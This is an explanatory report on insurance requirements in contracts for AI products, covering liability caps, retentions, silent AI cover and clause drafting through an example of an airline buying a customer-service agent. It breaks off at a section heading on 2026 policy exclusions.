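# Insurance requirements in AI supply contracts as an indirect safety lever

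## What an insurance requirement does and how it might make AI safer

An insurance requirement is a contract term that obliges one party to carry specified insurance and prove that it does. Companies have long included such terms in contracts with suppliers and contractors, usually alongside a promise to cover the other side's losses. In an AI contract, the seller must carry the insurance, which pays when the product harms someone or, under some policies, performs worse than the seller guaranteed. Dawson (2026) reported in *Covering AI*, a newsletter of the AI insurer Armilla, that large companies had begun asking their AI suppliers for insurance that specifically names AI risks.

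Some researchers hope that insurance requirements will make AI safer as well as cover losses. Insurers lose money when the AI they cover fails, so they may insist on safer practices before they agree to cover it. A private contract between two companies would then partly serve as safety regulation.

### Who is involved

An airline might buy an AI agent to answer its passengers' questions. The underlying model comes from a frontier developer, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A vendor pays for access to the model, adds instructions and a connection to booking records, and sells the result as a customer-service agent. The airline is the buyer and puts the agent on its website. A passenger who loses money by relying on a false answer is the injured third party. She has a contract with the airline but not with the vendor or the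 frontier developer.

Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate unreliable AI agents.

After such a failure, the passenger claims against the airline, the airline seeks to recover its losses from the vendor, and the vendor claims on its insurance. The insurer may have bought cover from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Under one common arrangement, excess-of-loss reinsurance, the insurer pays claims up to a fixed amount and the reinsurer pays the rest. Insurers want this cover because a flaw in one widely used model could lead to claims from many vendors at once.

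### How a policy pays

Suppose the vendor has $2 million in assets and pays a $60,000 premium for a year of liability insurance, which covers what the vendor legally owes to others and usually its defence costs. The vendor pays the first $100,000 of each loss (the retention). The insurer pays the rest, up to $5 million per claim (the limit) and $5 million for all claims in the year (the aggregate limit).

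The agent then misstates the rebooking rules to thousands of passengers. The airline compensates them and recovers $1.5 million from the vendor. The vendor pays $100,000 of this and the insurer pays $1.4 million, which leaves $3.6 million of the aggregate limit. Later that year, a hotel chain that uses the same agent but has never dealt with the airline wins $4 million from the vendor. This claim falls under the same aggregate limit. After the retention, $3.9 million would qualify for payment, but only $3.6 million is left, so the vendor has to pay $400,000, including the retention.

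Exclusions and conditions can invalidate all of these calculations. An exclusion removes a type of loss from cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through standard business policies. A condition is a requirement that the policyholder must meet to qualify for payment, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the US insurance regulators' association.

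### An indemnity and the money behind it

The airline's contract will probably also contain an indemnity, the vendor's promise to bear specified losses that the airline suffers. An indemnity creates a debt, and insurance is one possible source of money to pay it. UTCLE's *Indemnification and Insurance* (2019), a set of training slides for company lawyers, distinguishes the two by solvency, since an indemnity doesn't assure the airline that the vendor can pay. The Utah Division of Risk Management's *Indemnification and Insurance in Contracts* advises asking for both.

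Buyers can easily miss that a cap on the vendor's liability also limits what its insurance will pay. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, from the US law firm Honigman, reports that most AI vendor agreements cap the vendor's total liability, including indemnities, at 12 months of fees. If the airline pays $100,000 a year, the vendor can owe it at most $100,000. Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes, and the retention in the example is also $100,000. The insurer would therefore pay nothing toward the airline's claim, and a certificate showing a $5 million limit would be worthless to the airline.

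Vendors have reasons to cap their liability. The law firm Fenwick passes on advice that AI start-ups should tie their indemnities to fees paid and not assume that insurance will cover the shortfall. Honigman reads tight caps as a sign that the vendor cannot insure the risk itself. Either way, a buyer has to negotiate the cap and the insurance together.

### Paying for harm and preventing it

An insurance requirement can ensure there is money to compensate people who suffer a loss, and it can help prevent the loss. The law professor Steven Shavell is the main theorist of compulsory liability insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), he suspects that most such requirements exist to provide compensation, but he thinks prevention is the best justification for them, because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver money. He cites a survey of the US tort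 system that found victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out.

The case for prevention starts from a problem that Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could order, and it then has too little reason to avoid causing harm. In a later example of his, someone has $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the expected liability is only $1,000 because nobody can collect more than the $100,000. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $100 in expected liability. If the person must buy $500,000 of cover, and the insurer sets the premium according to the precautions it sees, the same precaution saves $500 in premium.

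Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, h the harm, and y the party's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A party whose assets are less than the harm minimises x + p(x)y, and so takes too little care. If an insurance requirement raises the party's combined assets and cover to z, and the insurer can observe x, the party minimises x + p(x)z. Raising z towards h raises care towards the best level.

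Judgment-proof parties rarely buy this insurance voluntarily. In the example, nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for protection against losses that bankruptcy already spares the person. A legislature or a customer therefore needs to require it.

But insurance also weakens the incentive to take care, because someone else bears the loss. This effect is called moral hazard. Shavell gives the case of a person with $200,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. Without insurance, this person could lose the full $100,000. With $80,000 of cover, they could lose only $20,000, so they have less reason to be careful. The effect is subtler for a party that liability would bankrupt anyway, because it has less left to lose once it has paid the premium.

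Which effect wins depends, in Shavell's model, on whether the insurer can observe care. If it can, a requirement tends to improve care. If it cannot, compulsory cover makes the people who buy it less careful than they would have been without it, and a rule that simply keeps out parties with few assets may do better. A buyer could apply the same idea by choosing a vendor with a strong balance sheet. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the reduction in harm that survives after subtracting moral hazard the net regulatory effect. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.)

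Shavell finds that insurance requirements tend to do more harm than good when the people harmed are the firm's own customers. Customers already allow for the danger when they decide what to buy, so a safer firm can charge more. Trout likewise sees less room for insurers to improve safety where customers bear the harm than where outsiders do. The airline is a customer, which raises the question of why it should require insurance instead of just paying more for a better agent.

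If an insurance requirement makes AI safer, it must do so by giving customers information. Customers can reward safety only if they can see it, and an airline cannot easily tell how often an agent will invent a refund policy. Trout recognises this, arguing that an insurer's judgement of a product is credible because the insurer pays if it is wrong. The argument for a requirement is also stronger when the product harms people who never chose it and whose losses nobody can pass back to the vendor.

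An insurance clause can secure compensation without helping to prevent harm. For example, an insurer might base its premium on the vendor's revenue, never examine the agent, and still pay every claim promptly. The two purposes can also conflict. A large retention keeps the vendor careful, but the airline must collect that part of its loss from the vendor's own funds. A higher limit makes more money available for the airline's claim but leaves the vendor with less to lose. If an insurer refuses to pay because the vendor broke a safety condition, it enforces the condition but leaves the airline without the insurance money.

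### Five links from the contract to the model

The argument is that an insurance requirement improves safety in steps. The buyer demands insurance, so the vendor has to seek it. The insurer then inspects and sets conditions, which lead the vendor to change its product and press the frontier developer for a safer model.

**The buyer demands cover.** This demand has little effect unless the buyer can insist on it and the clause names AI losses. Dawson quotes a contract from a Fortune 100 company that requires cover for biased algorithms, copyright infringement, regulatory penalties and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Dawson says limits often exceed 10 million per claim. Armilla sells this kind of cover and Dawson gives no count of contracts, so the report is good evidence that such clauses exist but weak evidence of how common they are. The vendors it describes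 all have revenue of at least $100 million, and a vendor with $2 million in assets may lose the sale.

**The vendor has to seek new cover.** If the vendor can satisfy the clause with a certificate for a policy it already holds, no underwriter reassesses the agent. This is a real possibility. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent AI cover, meaning policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers are closing this route by adding exclusions, but that helps only if some other insurer will sell the missing cover at a price the vendor can afford. A large vendor may also be able to avoid outside underwriting by using a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that insures it. The vendor would then meet the clause while the risk stayed within its own corporate group.

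**The insurer inspects and sets conditions.** This depends on whether the insurer can tell a careful vendor from a careless one, and whether trying to is profitable. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives commercial reasons for insurers to try. Lower risk allows cheaper premiums, which attract customers, and fewer accidents after the sale mean fewer claims. The insurer can require a safety standard, price according to risk, audit the vendor or refuse claims if the vendor breaches its conditions. Trout also notes that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with a nuclear power plant.

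Sceptics reply that insurers have underpriced risk to win market share and have accepted box-ticking in place of safety. Practice so far partly supports them. An insurance professional interviewed by Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, described insurers' attention to AI governance as "directional rather than formalized". Trout argues that even crude pricing does some good, since premiums that rise with the scale of use discourage reckless expansion. That may be true, but such a premium gives the airline's vendor no reason to fix its agent.

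**The vendor changes its product.** The vendor in the example could restrict the agent to quoting published fare rules, send refund disputes to a person, and log every answer. It will do so if the insurer's terms make that cheaper than carrying on as before. Price alone may not be enough, because a 20% discount on a $60,000 premium saves $12,000 a year, which pays for very little engineering. Refusal of cover is a much stronger threat, because the vendor would lose the airline's contract.

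The change must also reduce harm, not just the vendor's legal exposure. Trout concedes that insurers do not always care about the difference. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowered the risk of paying damages, but the policyholder learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

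**The vendor presses the frontier developer.** To do this, the vendor must be able to switch to another developer or be a large enough customer to have influence. A small vendor has few alternatives and little influence, because three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Its contract with the developer will not help much, because model providers' terms frequently disclaim liability for the accuracy of outputs, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

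The insurer could still apply pressure by charging vendors more when they build on a riskier model, but it will do so only if it would have to pay for the model's failures. Trout and colleagues, who want AI insurance to grow, nevertheless advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers, because one defect could hit thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer that takes this advice has little reason to care which model the vendor chose, and the vendor bears that risk with its own $2 million.

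## Writing the insurance clause

A buyer directly controls only the first of these links, through the wording of its contract. It can borrow much of that wording from the insurance schedules that public bodies have long published for their technology suppliers, which include standard terms on proof of cover, retentions, cancellation and subcontractors. The buyer will usually have to write its own terms on AI.

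### How often buyers ask for AI cover

The County of Los Angeles' *Insurance and Indemnification Manual* (2026) has a full schedule of insurance terms for information technology contracts, but the schedule does not mention AI. Alliant's *Insurance Requirements in Contracts* (2026), the insurance broker's manual for public agencies, discusses generative AI and lists an airline chatbot that promises a false discount among possible coverage problems. Its sample schedule for technology contracts still has no AI item, and its editors expect agencies to proceed case by case "until a settled pattern emerges". The European Commission's model clauses for public purchases of AI (2023) contain no liability terms and leave the subject to the main contract. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, called the March 2025 update "really minor".

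Sellers of AI insurance describe a very different market. Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) states that Fortune 1000 buyers now ask for proof of AI cover as a standard condition, and it describes three sales that stalled until the vendor could provide that proof. One vendor was an early-stage company with a voice agent for call centres, which shows that buyers make this demand of start-ups too. But like Dawson's report, these cases come from a seller that mostly meets vendors already looking for cover, so they don't show how common the demand is.

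EPIC Brokers' *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026) makes a weaker claim, although EPIC also earns money from selling insurance. It reports that most enterprise buyers are starting to require cyber insurance and technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), which covers a technology supplier's professional mistakes. Neither policy has to mention AI. Honigman adds that many vendors have not yet bought AI-specific cover, which would be odd if most large customers insisted on it.

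Surveys do not show how many companies require AI insurance from their vendors, because their questions are about companies' own insurance. Risk & Insurance's *Businesses Want to Insure Against AI Risks as Adoption Soars* (2025) reports that over 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers wanted cover for generative AI, but a company can want that without requiring anything from its vendors. Gartner (2026) likewise advises general counsel to assess AI insurance for their own firms. AI-specific requirements exist in some large private contracts but not in these public schedules, and nobody seems to have counted them.

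Where insurance requirements exist, they come with other safety terms. The contracts that Dawson reviewed also require vendors to test their compliance every year, get the customer's approval before deploying or updating an AI system, and open their systems to audit until two years after the contract ends. If vendors under these contracts become more careful, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the insurance.

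### Which losses the policy must cover

The Fortune 100 clause that Dawson quotes requires the vendor to insure against "AI-related risks", followed by a list of examples, in amounts satisfactory to the customer. No insurer covers every AI-related risk, so a vendor could be in breach on the day it signs. The clause also doesn't name an amount, so the vendor doesn't know how much cover to ask an insurer for.

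A better starting point is how the product could fail. The airline's agent is most likely to cost people money by telling them something false. General liability insurance, the first item in most schedules, would not cover that loss, because it covers bodily injury, property damage and a short list of personal injuries. The County of Los Angeles requires tech E&O from software suppliers because their products tend to cause economic rather than physical losses. A hiring tool needs cover for discrimination claims, and an image generator needs cover for copyright claims. In Dawson's examples, customers of HR technology firms asked for discrimination cover, and a customer of a video generation company asked for copyright and bias cover.

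The clause should name the product and the kinds of failure and loss that the insurance must cover, including money the buyer has to pay its own customers. It should also require cover for faults that began in another company's model. The buyer has to check a policy's exclusions separately to see whether it meets these requirements.

Each risk added to the clause raises a small vendor's costs. The vendor may need a new policy, and fewer insurers will offer one as the list of risks grows. The maker of a scheduling assistant gains nothing from copyright cover, and a customer who demands it will pay for it through a higher price.

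### Liability or performance insurance

Suppose the vendor guarantees that its agent will resolve 80% of passengers' questions correctly, but the agent resolves only 65%. The airline hires temporary staff to answer the rest. No passenger has a claim, and the vendor may not have been negligent, but the airline has lost money. Performance insurance can fund the refund or credit the vendor promised for this case, but liability insurance often will not. According to Armilla, the standard tech E&O policy excludes liability the vendor took on by contract, and many performance guarantees fall under that exclusion.

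The same exclusion can affect indemnities. The County of Los Angeles has its contractors accept all liability connected with the contract, except for losses from the county's sole negligence or wilful misconduct. This indemnity can apply even when the contractor did nothing wrong, but an insurer that covers only the contractor's own errors may refuse to pay for the rest. EPIC Brokers advises buyers to match the insurance to the indemnity as far as they can. The buyer should ask the vendor's broker which parts of the indemnity the policy would not cover.

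Performance insurance requires a measurable standard. Honigman reports that AI vendors routinely disclaim any warranty of performance, which leaves them with no performance guarantee to insure. EPIC Brokers considers a promise of zero errors unrealistic and suggests measurable accuracy targets instead. Measurement also has some safety value because the insurer has to examine how the agent behaves. But averages can hide the most serious failures. For example, an agent could answer 97% of questions correctly and still invent a refund policy in the other 3%.

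For a product that deals with the public, liability insurance should usually come first, since claims by outsiders can be many times the contract price. Performance insurance suits a product whose main risk is that it doesn't work. Requiring both means two premiums, which a small vendor may struggle to pay. If the buyer's only worry is that a custom system will never arrive, it could ask for a performance bond, a third party's promise to pay if the vendor fails to deliver. Alliant suggests bonds for customised information systems.

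### The limit and the liability cap

The County of Los Angeles advises against setting the limit by the size of the contract, as buyers are often tempted to do, because a shuttle bus service under a contract worth a few thousand dollars could injure a busload of people. For technology suppliers, it asks for at least $10 million of tech E&O where the work could affect a major system such as payroll, and at least $2 million where the effect would be minimal. Alliant's sample schedule requires $2 million of tech E&O and $2 million of cyber cover. Alliant tells agencies to estimate the damage if the contractor completely mismanaged the work, and to require more cover if that figure is higher.

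The County of Los Angeles has a formula for personal data. In its example for a smaller company, the limit is $3 million plus $5 for each personal record the contractor can see, or $10 for each health record, so a contractor that can see 100,000 personal records needs a limit of $3.5 million. AI has no accepted equivalent, but a buyer can build one from the number of people the system deals with, the cost of a mistake and the time it takes to notice. If the airline's agent handles 20,000 conversations a day, and a faulty update makes it misstate a rule in 2% of them at a cost of $150 each, the airline loses $60,000 a day. If the airline takes a month to notice, it loses $1.8 million. If it checks transcripts weekly, it loses at most $420,000. The buyer can also use this kind of estimate to see which precautions would let it accept a lower limit.

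A low liability cap can make a high insurance limit useless, as it did with the airline's $100,000 contract. Suppose the airline now has a larger contract that pays the vendor $2 million a year and caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The vendor has a $10 million policy with a $250,000 retention, and it is responsible for a failure that costs the airline $15 million.

The cap limits the vendor's liability to $2 million. The vendor pays the $250,000 retention, the insurer pays $1.75 million, and the airline bears the remaining $13 million of the loss. More than $8 million of the insurance goes unused. If the contract had capped liability at $10 million, the insurer would have paid $9.75 million and the airline would have borne $5 million.

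| | Cap of $2 million | Cap of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's loss | $15 million | $15 million |
| Vendor owes | $2 million | $10 million |
| Vendor pays itself | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Insurer pays | $1.75 million | $9.75 million |
| Airline keeps | $13 million | $5 million |

Let L be the loss for which the vendor would be liable without a cap, C the cap, R the retention and M the policy limit. The vendor owes D, the smaller of L and C. If D is greater than R, the insurer pays the smaller of M and D − R; otherwise it pays nothing. The vendor must pay the rest of D, and the buyer bears L − D plus any part of D that the vendor can't pay. This assumes that the policy covers the loss and that legal costs have not used up part of the limit.

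The vendor pays the same $250,000 under both caps. Raising the cap to the level of the insurance moves $8 million of the loss from the airline to the insurer, and the vendor's direct cost is any increase in its premium. This gives the airline a good argument in negotiation. Removing the cap entirely would be much harder for the vendor, because it would owe $15 million and have to pay $4.75 million of that itself, on top of the retention and the insurer's $10 million.

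The cap also affects the insurer's interest in safety. An insurer that can lose at most $1.75 million on this customer has much less reason to examine the agent than one that can lose $9.75 million. A buyer that negotiates a high limit but accepts a low cap weakens the pressure it hoped the insurance would create.

A contract can raise the cap in several ways. It can set a "super-cap", a separate and higher cap for specified losses, which EPIC Brokers says buyers now commonly demand for AI. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use 'requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation'* reports that financial services customers use super-caps for a supplier's misuse of their data. The contract can also exempt some claims from the cap, as Alliant recommends for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fraud and third-party claims. A simple way to tie the cap to the vendor's insurance would be to set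 the cap for AI losses at the greater of a year's fees and the insurance limit that the contract requires.

The buyer should also check the contract for a waiver of consequential damages, which frees the vendor from paying for indirect losses such as lost profits. A higher cap doesn't help the buyer recover losses that the waiver excludes. Honigman advises buyers to exempt third-party claims over AI outputs from the waiver.

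Vendors may refuse all this. Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026), an account of two discussions with in-house lawyers in July 2026, describes vendors resisting terms that used to be routine, including uncapped liability for breaches of confidentiality. A buyer that cannot change the liability cap should at least stop paying, through the vendor's prices, for insurance it could never use.

### One limit shared by many customers

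The calculation so far assumes that the airline is the only customer with a claim. Pinsent Masons bases the case for higher liability on the risk that an AI failure will be systemic. If the vendor runs one system for all its customers, a single bad update could harm all of them in the same week.

Suppose 50 customers each have a $2 million cap and suffer losses at least that large. The vendor owes $100 million. If its policy has an aggregate limit of $10 million, the insurance covers about ten cents of each dollar owed, or $200,000 per customer. The customers might not get equal shares. If the insurer pays claims in the order they arrive and applies the $250,000 retention to each, the first five customers receive $1.75 million each, the sixth receives $1.25 million and the other 44 receive nothing from the insurer.

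Higher liability caps don't help here. If all 50 customers had raised their caps to $10 million and lost $15 million each, the vendor would owe $500 million, and the same policy would cover 2% of that. An equal share would still be $200,000 per customer. A higher cap helps a buyer most when no other customer has a claim.

The airline could ask for a limit reserved for its own contract. Alliant's sample schedule has a similar requirement for general liability, where any aggregate limit must either apply separately to the project or be twice the limit for one occurrence. It also suggests a project-specific policy where the risk is large enough. A separate policy for each customer would be very expensive for a small vendor. It would be cheaper to require the vendor to disclose how many customers share the policy and report any claim that uses up much of the aggregate limit. The buyer can then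 ask for the limit to be restored, or use the agent less until it is. But if the same failure affected many customers at once, the report would come too late.

### The retention

A retention that seems modest to the buyer can be more than a small vendor has. In the example with the $10 million cap, the airline needs someone to pay the $250,000 retention before the insurer pays $9.75 million. If the same failure has bankrupted the vendor, the retention may go unpaid, and under some policies the insurer then owes nothing.

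Public schedules handle this in several ways. Alliant has the vendor declare its retention for approval, and asks for policy wording that lets the buyer pay it in the vendor's place. CSURMA's *Insurance Requirements in Technology Contracts* (2026), a set of training slides from California State University's risk pool, gives the same advice. It would be worth it for the airline to pay $250,000 to release $9.75 million. The County of Los Angeles can require a lower retention, or a bond that guarantees the vendor will pay it. The County also requires insurance certificates to show any retention above $50,000.

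A lower retention raises the premium, and a bond ties up a small vendor's credit. A term that lets the buyer pay the retention costs very little, so it is probably the best one to insist on. It also keeps a solvent vendor's own money at stake.

The buyer should treat a captive insurer as a very large retention, since the vendor's own group pays the claims. The County of Los Angeles reserves the right to review and approve captives and other forms of self-insurance. Alliant advises agencies to examine a self-insured contractor's audited accounts and mentions a bond or letter of credit as further security.

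### Additional-insured status

An additional insured is someone other than the policyholder whom the policy covers. If a visitor trips over a contractor's cable and sues the building's owner, the contractor's insurer can defend the owner directly. Buyers often ask for this status on every policy, and a vendor can usually provide it on general liability insurance at little cost.

CSURMA tells its members that they cannot get additional insured status on tech E&O policies and will rarely get it on cyber insurance, where it would cover only third-party claims. Alliant explains that the insurer priced the policy on the contractor's professional record and doesn't want to take on the buyer's professional risks as well. The County of Los Angeles warns that insurers generally refuse the status on professional liability policies, but its schedule for service agreements still requires it for tech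 E&O. A small vendor that signs such a clause may be promising something it can't obtain.

Additional insured status can also harm the buyer. Some policies exclude claims by one insured against another, so if the airline becomes an insured, its own $15 million claim against the vendor could be excluded. Alliant tells buyers to check this with the insurer before they ask for the status. Honigman adds that the status doesn't protect the buyer from AI risks that the policy excludes.

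An AI buyer will therefore do better to ask for additional insured status on general liability only, and to rely on a well-funded indemnity for the agent's mistakes. Since 2013, standard forms for additional insureds have provided no more than the contract requires, so a clause requiring $2 million may secure only $2 million of a $10 million policy. Alliant therefore describes its limits as minimums and entitles the agency to any broader cover or higher limits the contractor carries.

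### Claims made after the contract ends

Suppose the agent misleads passengers in November, the contract ends in December, and the passengers sue 18 months later. Tech E&O is normally written on a claims-made basis, so the insurer at the time of the claim pays, not the insurer at the time of the mistake. If the vendor has dropped its policy by then, it has no cover for the claim.

The usual solution is to require the vendor to keep the insurance for some years after the contract ends, or to buy an extended reporting period, often called a tail, which lets it report late claims under the old policy. The policy must also have a retroactive date before the work began, because the insurer won't cover mistakes made before that date. The County of Los Angeles requires three years of continued cover in its technology schedule. Alliant's schedule sets three years in its tech E&O paragraph and five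 in its general terms for claims-made policies. The State of Oregon accepts a reporting period of 24 months.

The retroactive date needs particular attention in AI contracts because a vendor that buys its first AI policy to satisfy a new customer may have already run the same agent for a year. If the retroactive date is the day the policy starts, the policy doesn't cover earlier mistakes. The date should be before the agent's first use for the buyer, including any pilot.

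A tail is a heavy burden for a start-up, which has to keep paying premiums after the contract income stops and may close before the tail ends. The County of Los Angeles warns that a contractor who buys professional liability insurance just for one contract may cancel it once the work is done, and recommends choosing firms that already carry it. Few AI vendors already carry AI-specific cover. A buyer could instead have the vendor price the tail at the start, and hold back part of the last payment until the vendor has bought it.

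### Subcontractors and model providers

Standard insurance schedules require coverage for everyone who works under the contract. The County of Los Angeles lets a contractor either include its subcontractors in its own policies or supply separate proof of their insurance. This requirement prevents a well-insured vendor from passing the risky work to an uninsured firm.

The rule is awkward in AI contracts because the vendor's most important supplier may be the frontier developer whose model it uses. Read literally, the rule would require a ten-person start-up to get an insurance certificate from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and make sure that it met the airline's terms. A start-up that small is unlikely to have the bargaining power to do this. The contract should therefore define which suppliers count as subcontractors. A firm the vendor hires to build or run part of the agent should meet the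 same insurance terms as the vendor.

The buyer can make the vendor liable for failures of the model itself. EPIC Brokers recommends that the vendor bear liability for everything it delegates, and Pinsent Masons advises customers to ask what terms the vendor has accepted from the model provider. If those terms don't protect the vendor enough, it may have to absorb the risk. Its policy must then cover losses from faults that begin in the model, but Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude those losses.

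### Notice and remedies

The County of Los Angeles requires ten days' notice before an insurer cancels a policy for non-payment, and 30 days' notice of any other cancellation or change. Either the insurer or the contractor may give notice, which is important because most insurers will not promise to notify the contractor's customer. Alliant reports that many risk managers now make the contractor responsible for giving notice. It concedes that this may mean relying on a party with a reason to hide the cancellation, but finds the arrangement tolerable because policies are rarely cancelled in the middle of a policy year.

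For AI, renewal is probably a greater danger than cancellation. An insurer can renew a policy at the same limit but add an AI exclusion, and a notice clause that mentions only cancellation would not cover this change. The contract should require the vendor to report any new exclusion or lower sub-limit that affects AI, and to send the renewal documents before the old policy expires. For a small vendor, this adds only some paperwork.

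Someone at the buyer also has to read the documents. The lawyers at Loeb's discussions said that oversight tends to decline after signing and that few companies know how to fix this. The County of Los Angeles includes a term under which it does not waive the insurance requirement by failing to object to a defective certificate. This preserves the county's claim for breach but does not provide any missing coverage.

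If cover lapses, the county can withhold payment, suspend or terminate the contract, and claim damages. It can also buy the missing insurance and deduct the premium from what it owes the contractor. Buying the insurance will often fail for AI, because a new insurer would need the vendor's cooperation to assess the agent, and the previous insurer may have withdrawn cover because it disliked what it found. Termination is a credible threat only if the buyer can manage without the product; an airline that has closed its call centre, for example, can't immediately switch off the agent that replaced it.

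A staged remedy is easier to use. The vendor might have 30 days to replace the cover, during which the agent could answer questions but not issue refunds or change bookings. The airline could then withhold part of the fees, and terminate the contract if the vendor still had no cover after 90 days. Withholding all the fees would hurt a small vendor most, and could bankrupt the company the airline expects to indemnify it. The contract should treat a vendor that stopped paying its premium differently from one whose insurer left the AI market. In the second case, the airline might accept a letter of credit or a lower coverage limit for a time.

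### Fitting the clause to a small vendor

The vendor in the first section paid $60,000 a year for $5 million of cover. If the airline were its only customer and paid $100,000 a year, the premium would take 60% of the vendor's revenue. With 20 customers of the same size, it would take 3%. So the cost falls hardest on a vendor with its first large customer. But those 20 customers would also share the $5 million of cover, which would leave each buyer less protected.

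Large vendors can often refuse an insurance clause. CSURMA calls the major technology suppliers "notoriously stingy" with indemnities and doubts that they will ever offer a customer their full insurance limits. The lawyers at Loeb's discussions likewise found that success depended on leverage such as deal size. A standard clause may therefore bind only small vendors, which would help established suppliers at the expense of new ones. One reason to press small vendors harder is that they are the most likely to be judgment-proof. But a buyer that drops the clause for a large vendor should at least check the company's accounts. Alliant advises agencies never to waive insurance merely because a contractor is large, since they normally can't verify that its assets would cover a loss.

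Some public buyers scale the insurance requirement to the risk. Sonoma County's *Contracts Exempt from Insurance Requirements* lets departments omit insurance from certain low-risk contracts but tells them to keep the indemnity. Alliant accepts lower limits from very small vendors after weighing the potential loss, the benefit of the service and what the vendor can afford. An AI tool that drafts internal meeting notes could reasonably qualify for such exceptions, but a chatbot that advises patients about medication should not, whatever the contract is worth.

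Alliant recommends sending out insurance terms before bidding, so that vendors can get quotes and include the premium in their price. In Armilla's examples, missing insurance held up the sale after the customer had approved the product. A buyer could also run a small pilot under ordinary tech E&O and require AI-specific cover before the full launch. Armilla offers to put cover in place within 24 hours, which would solve a start-up's immediate problem. But an insurer that moves this fast has little time to test the agent, so a buyer that wants the insurance to improve safety should ask what the insurer examined.

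Buyers can reward precautions through the insurance limit they set. When the County of Los Angeles sets a limit for privacy insurance, it considers the contractor's size and measures to prevent disclosure of data. An airline could similarly require $10 million of cover for an AI agent that can issue refunds by itself, and $2 million for one that only quotes published fare rules and passes disputes to a person. A vendor that can't afford the higher limit would have a reason to build the safer product, whether or not its insurer examines the agent.

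## Checking whether the vendor's existing policies cover AI losses

A vendor will usually try to satisfy an insurance requirement with the policies it already holds. The buyer must then check whether they cover the losses named in the contract, which is hard because insurers wrote most of those policies without AI in mind.

### Which policy might pay for which failure

Whether a policy applies usually depends much more on what the claimant alleges than on the technology involved. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls this "classification risk", because one AI system can lead to claims under several policies.

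General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. It might pay if a self-driving delivery van hits a cyclist. Technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance is the most likely policy to pay when an AI agent misstates a refund rule. Cyber insurance covers network break-ins and data breaches, and often fraud by impersonation. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks at present, but it wasn't designed for liability over false answers.

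Media liability insurance covers defamation and copyright infringement in published material, such as an AI-generated advertisement that copies a photograph. Directors and officers insurance (D&O) covers claims over how a company's leaders run it, and might pay if investors sue because the company exaggerated what its AI could do. Another law firm, Jones Day, says in *"A-Eye" on Coverage* that employment practices insurance may cover discrimination by a hiring tool. But that policy normally protects the employer that used the tool, so the vendor that built it should check its own tech E&O policy.

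A buyer shouldn't assume that a vendor with all these policies is fully covered for AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reproduces a table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight main types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover is available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90. Many of the 90 exclusions probably reflect the fact that different policies are meant to cover different risks. Employment insurance, for example, isn't meant to pay for a data breach.

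### Silent AI cover and silent cyber

Most of the cover a vendor already has for AI losses is silent, meaning the policy doesn't mention AI. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a September 2026 study of insurers' regulatory filings by the research institute RAND. RAND found that silent insurers were the largest group, although it identified them by elimination, after picking out the insurers that exclude AI or expressly cover it. RAND concluded that a silent policy may still cover AI losses but makes a dispute more likely.

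Insurers have had this problem before. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and some of them claimed on policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind. Insurers call such accidental exposure "silent cyber". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then told its members to state whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. By 2020 the rule applied to all property treaty business, a form of reinsurance.

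Leung and colleagues think silent AI cover raises a harder question than silent cyber did. For silent cyber, the parties had to work out whether a cyberattack was part of some other loss. They may now have to decide whether AI caused the loss, was a tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or was mostly irrelevant. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) quotes an executive at the insurance broker Marsh who expects that it will often be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the other causes.

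A vendor with a silent policy can reasonably argue that its tech E&O insurance covers the agent's errors if the policy covers errors in the vendor's software, the agent is part of that software, and no exclusion mentions AI. Jones Day, which advises policyholders, adds that courts read exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to write them clearly. The insurer might reply that the agent falls outside the services described in the policy, or that nobody at the vendor was negligent. The airline could wait years for the dispute to be resolved, and the vendor might run out of money before then.

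Silent cover also does very little to make the agent safer. According to the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market found that insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. Careless and careful vendors will therefore pay about the same premium for silent cover.

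### The standard exclusions of January 2026

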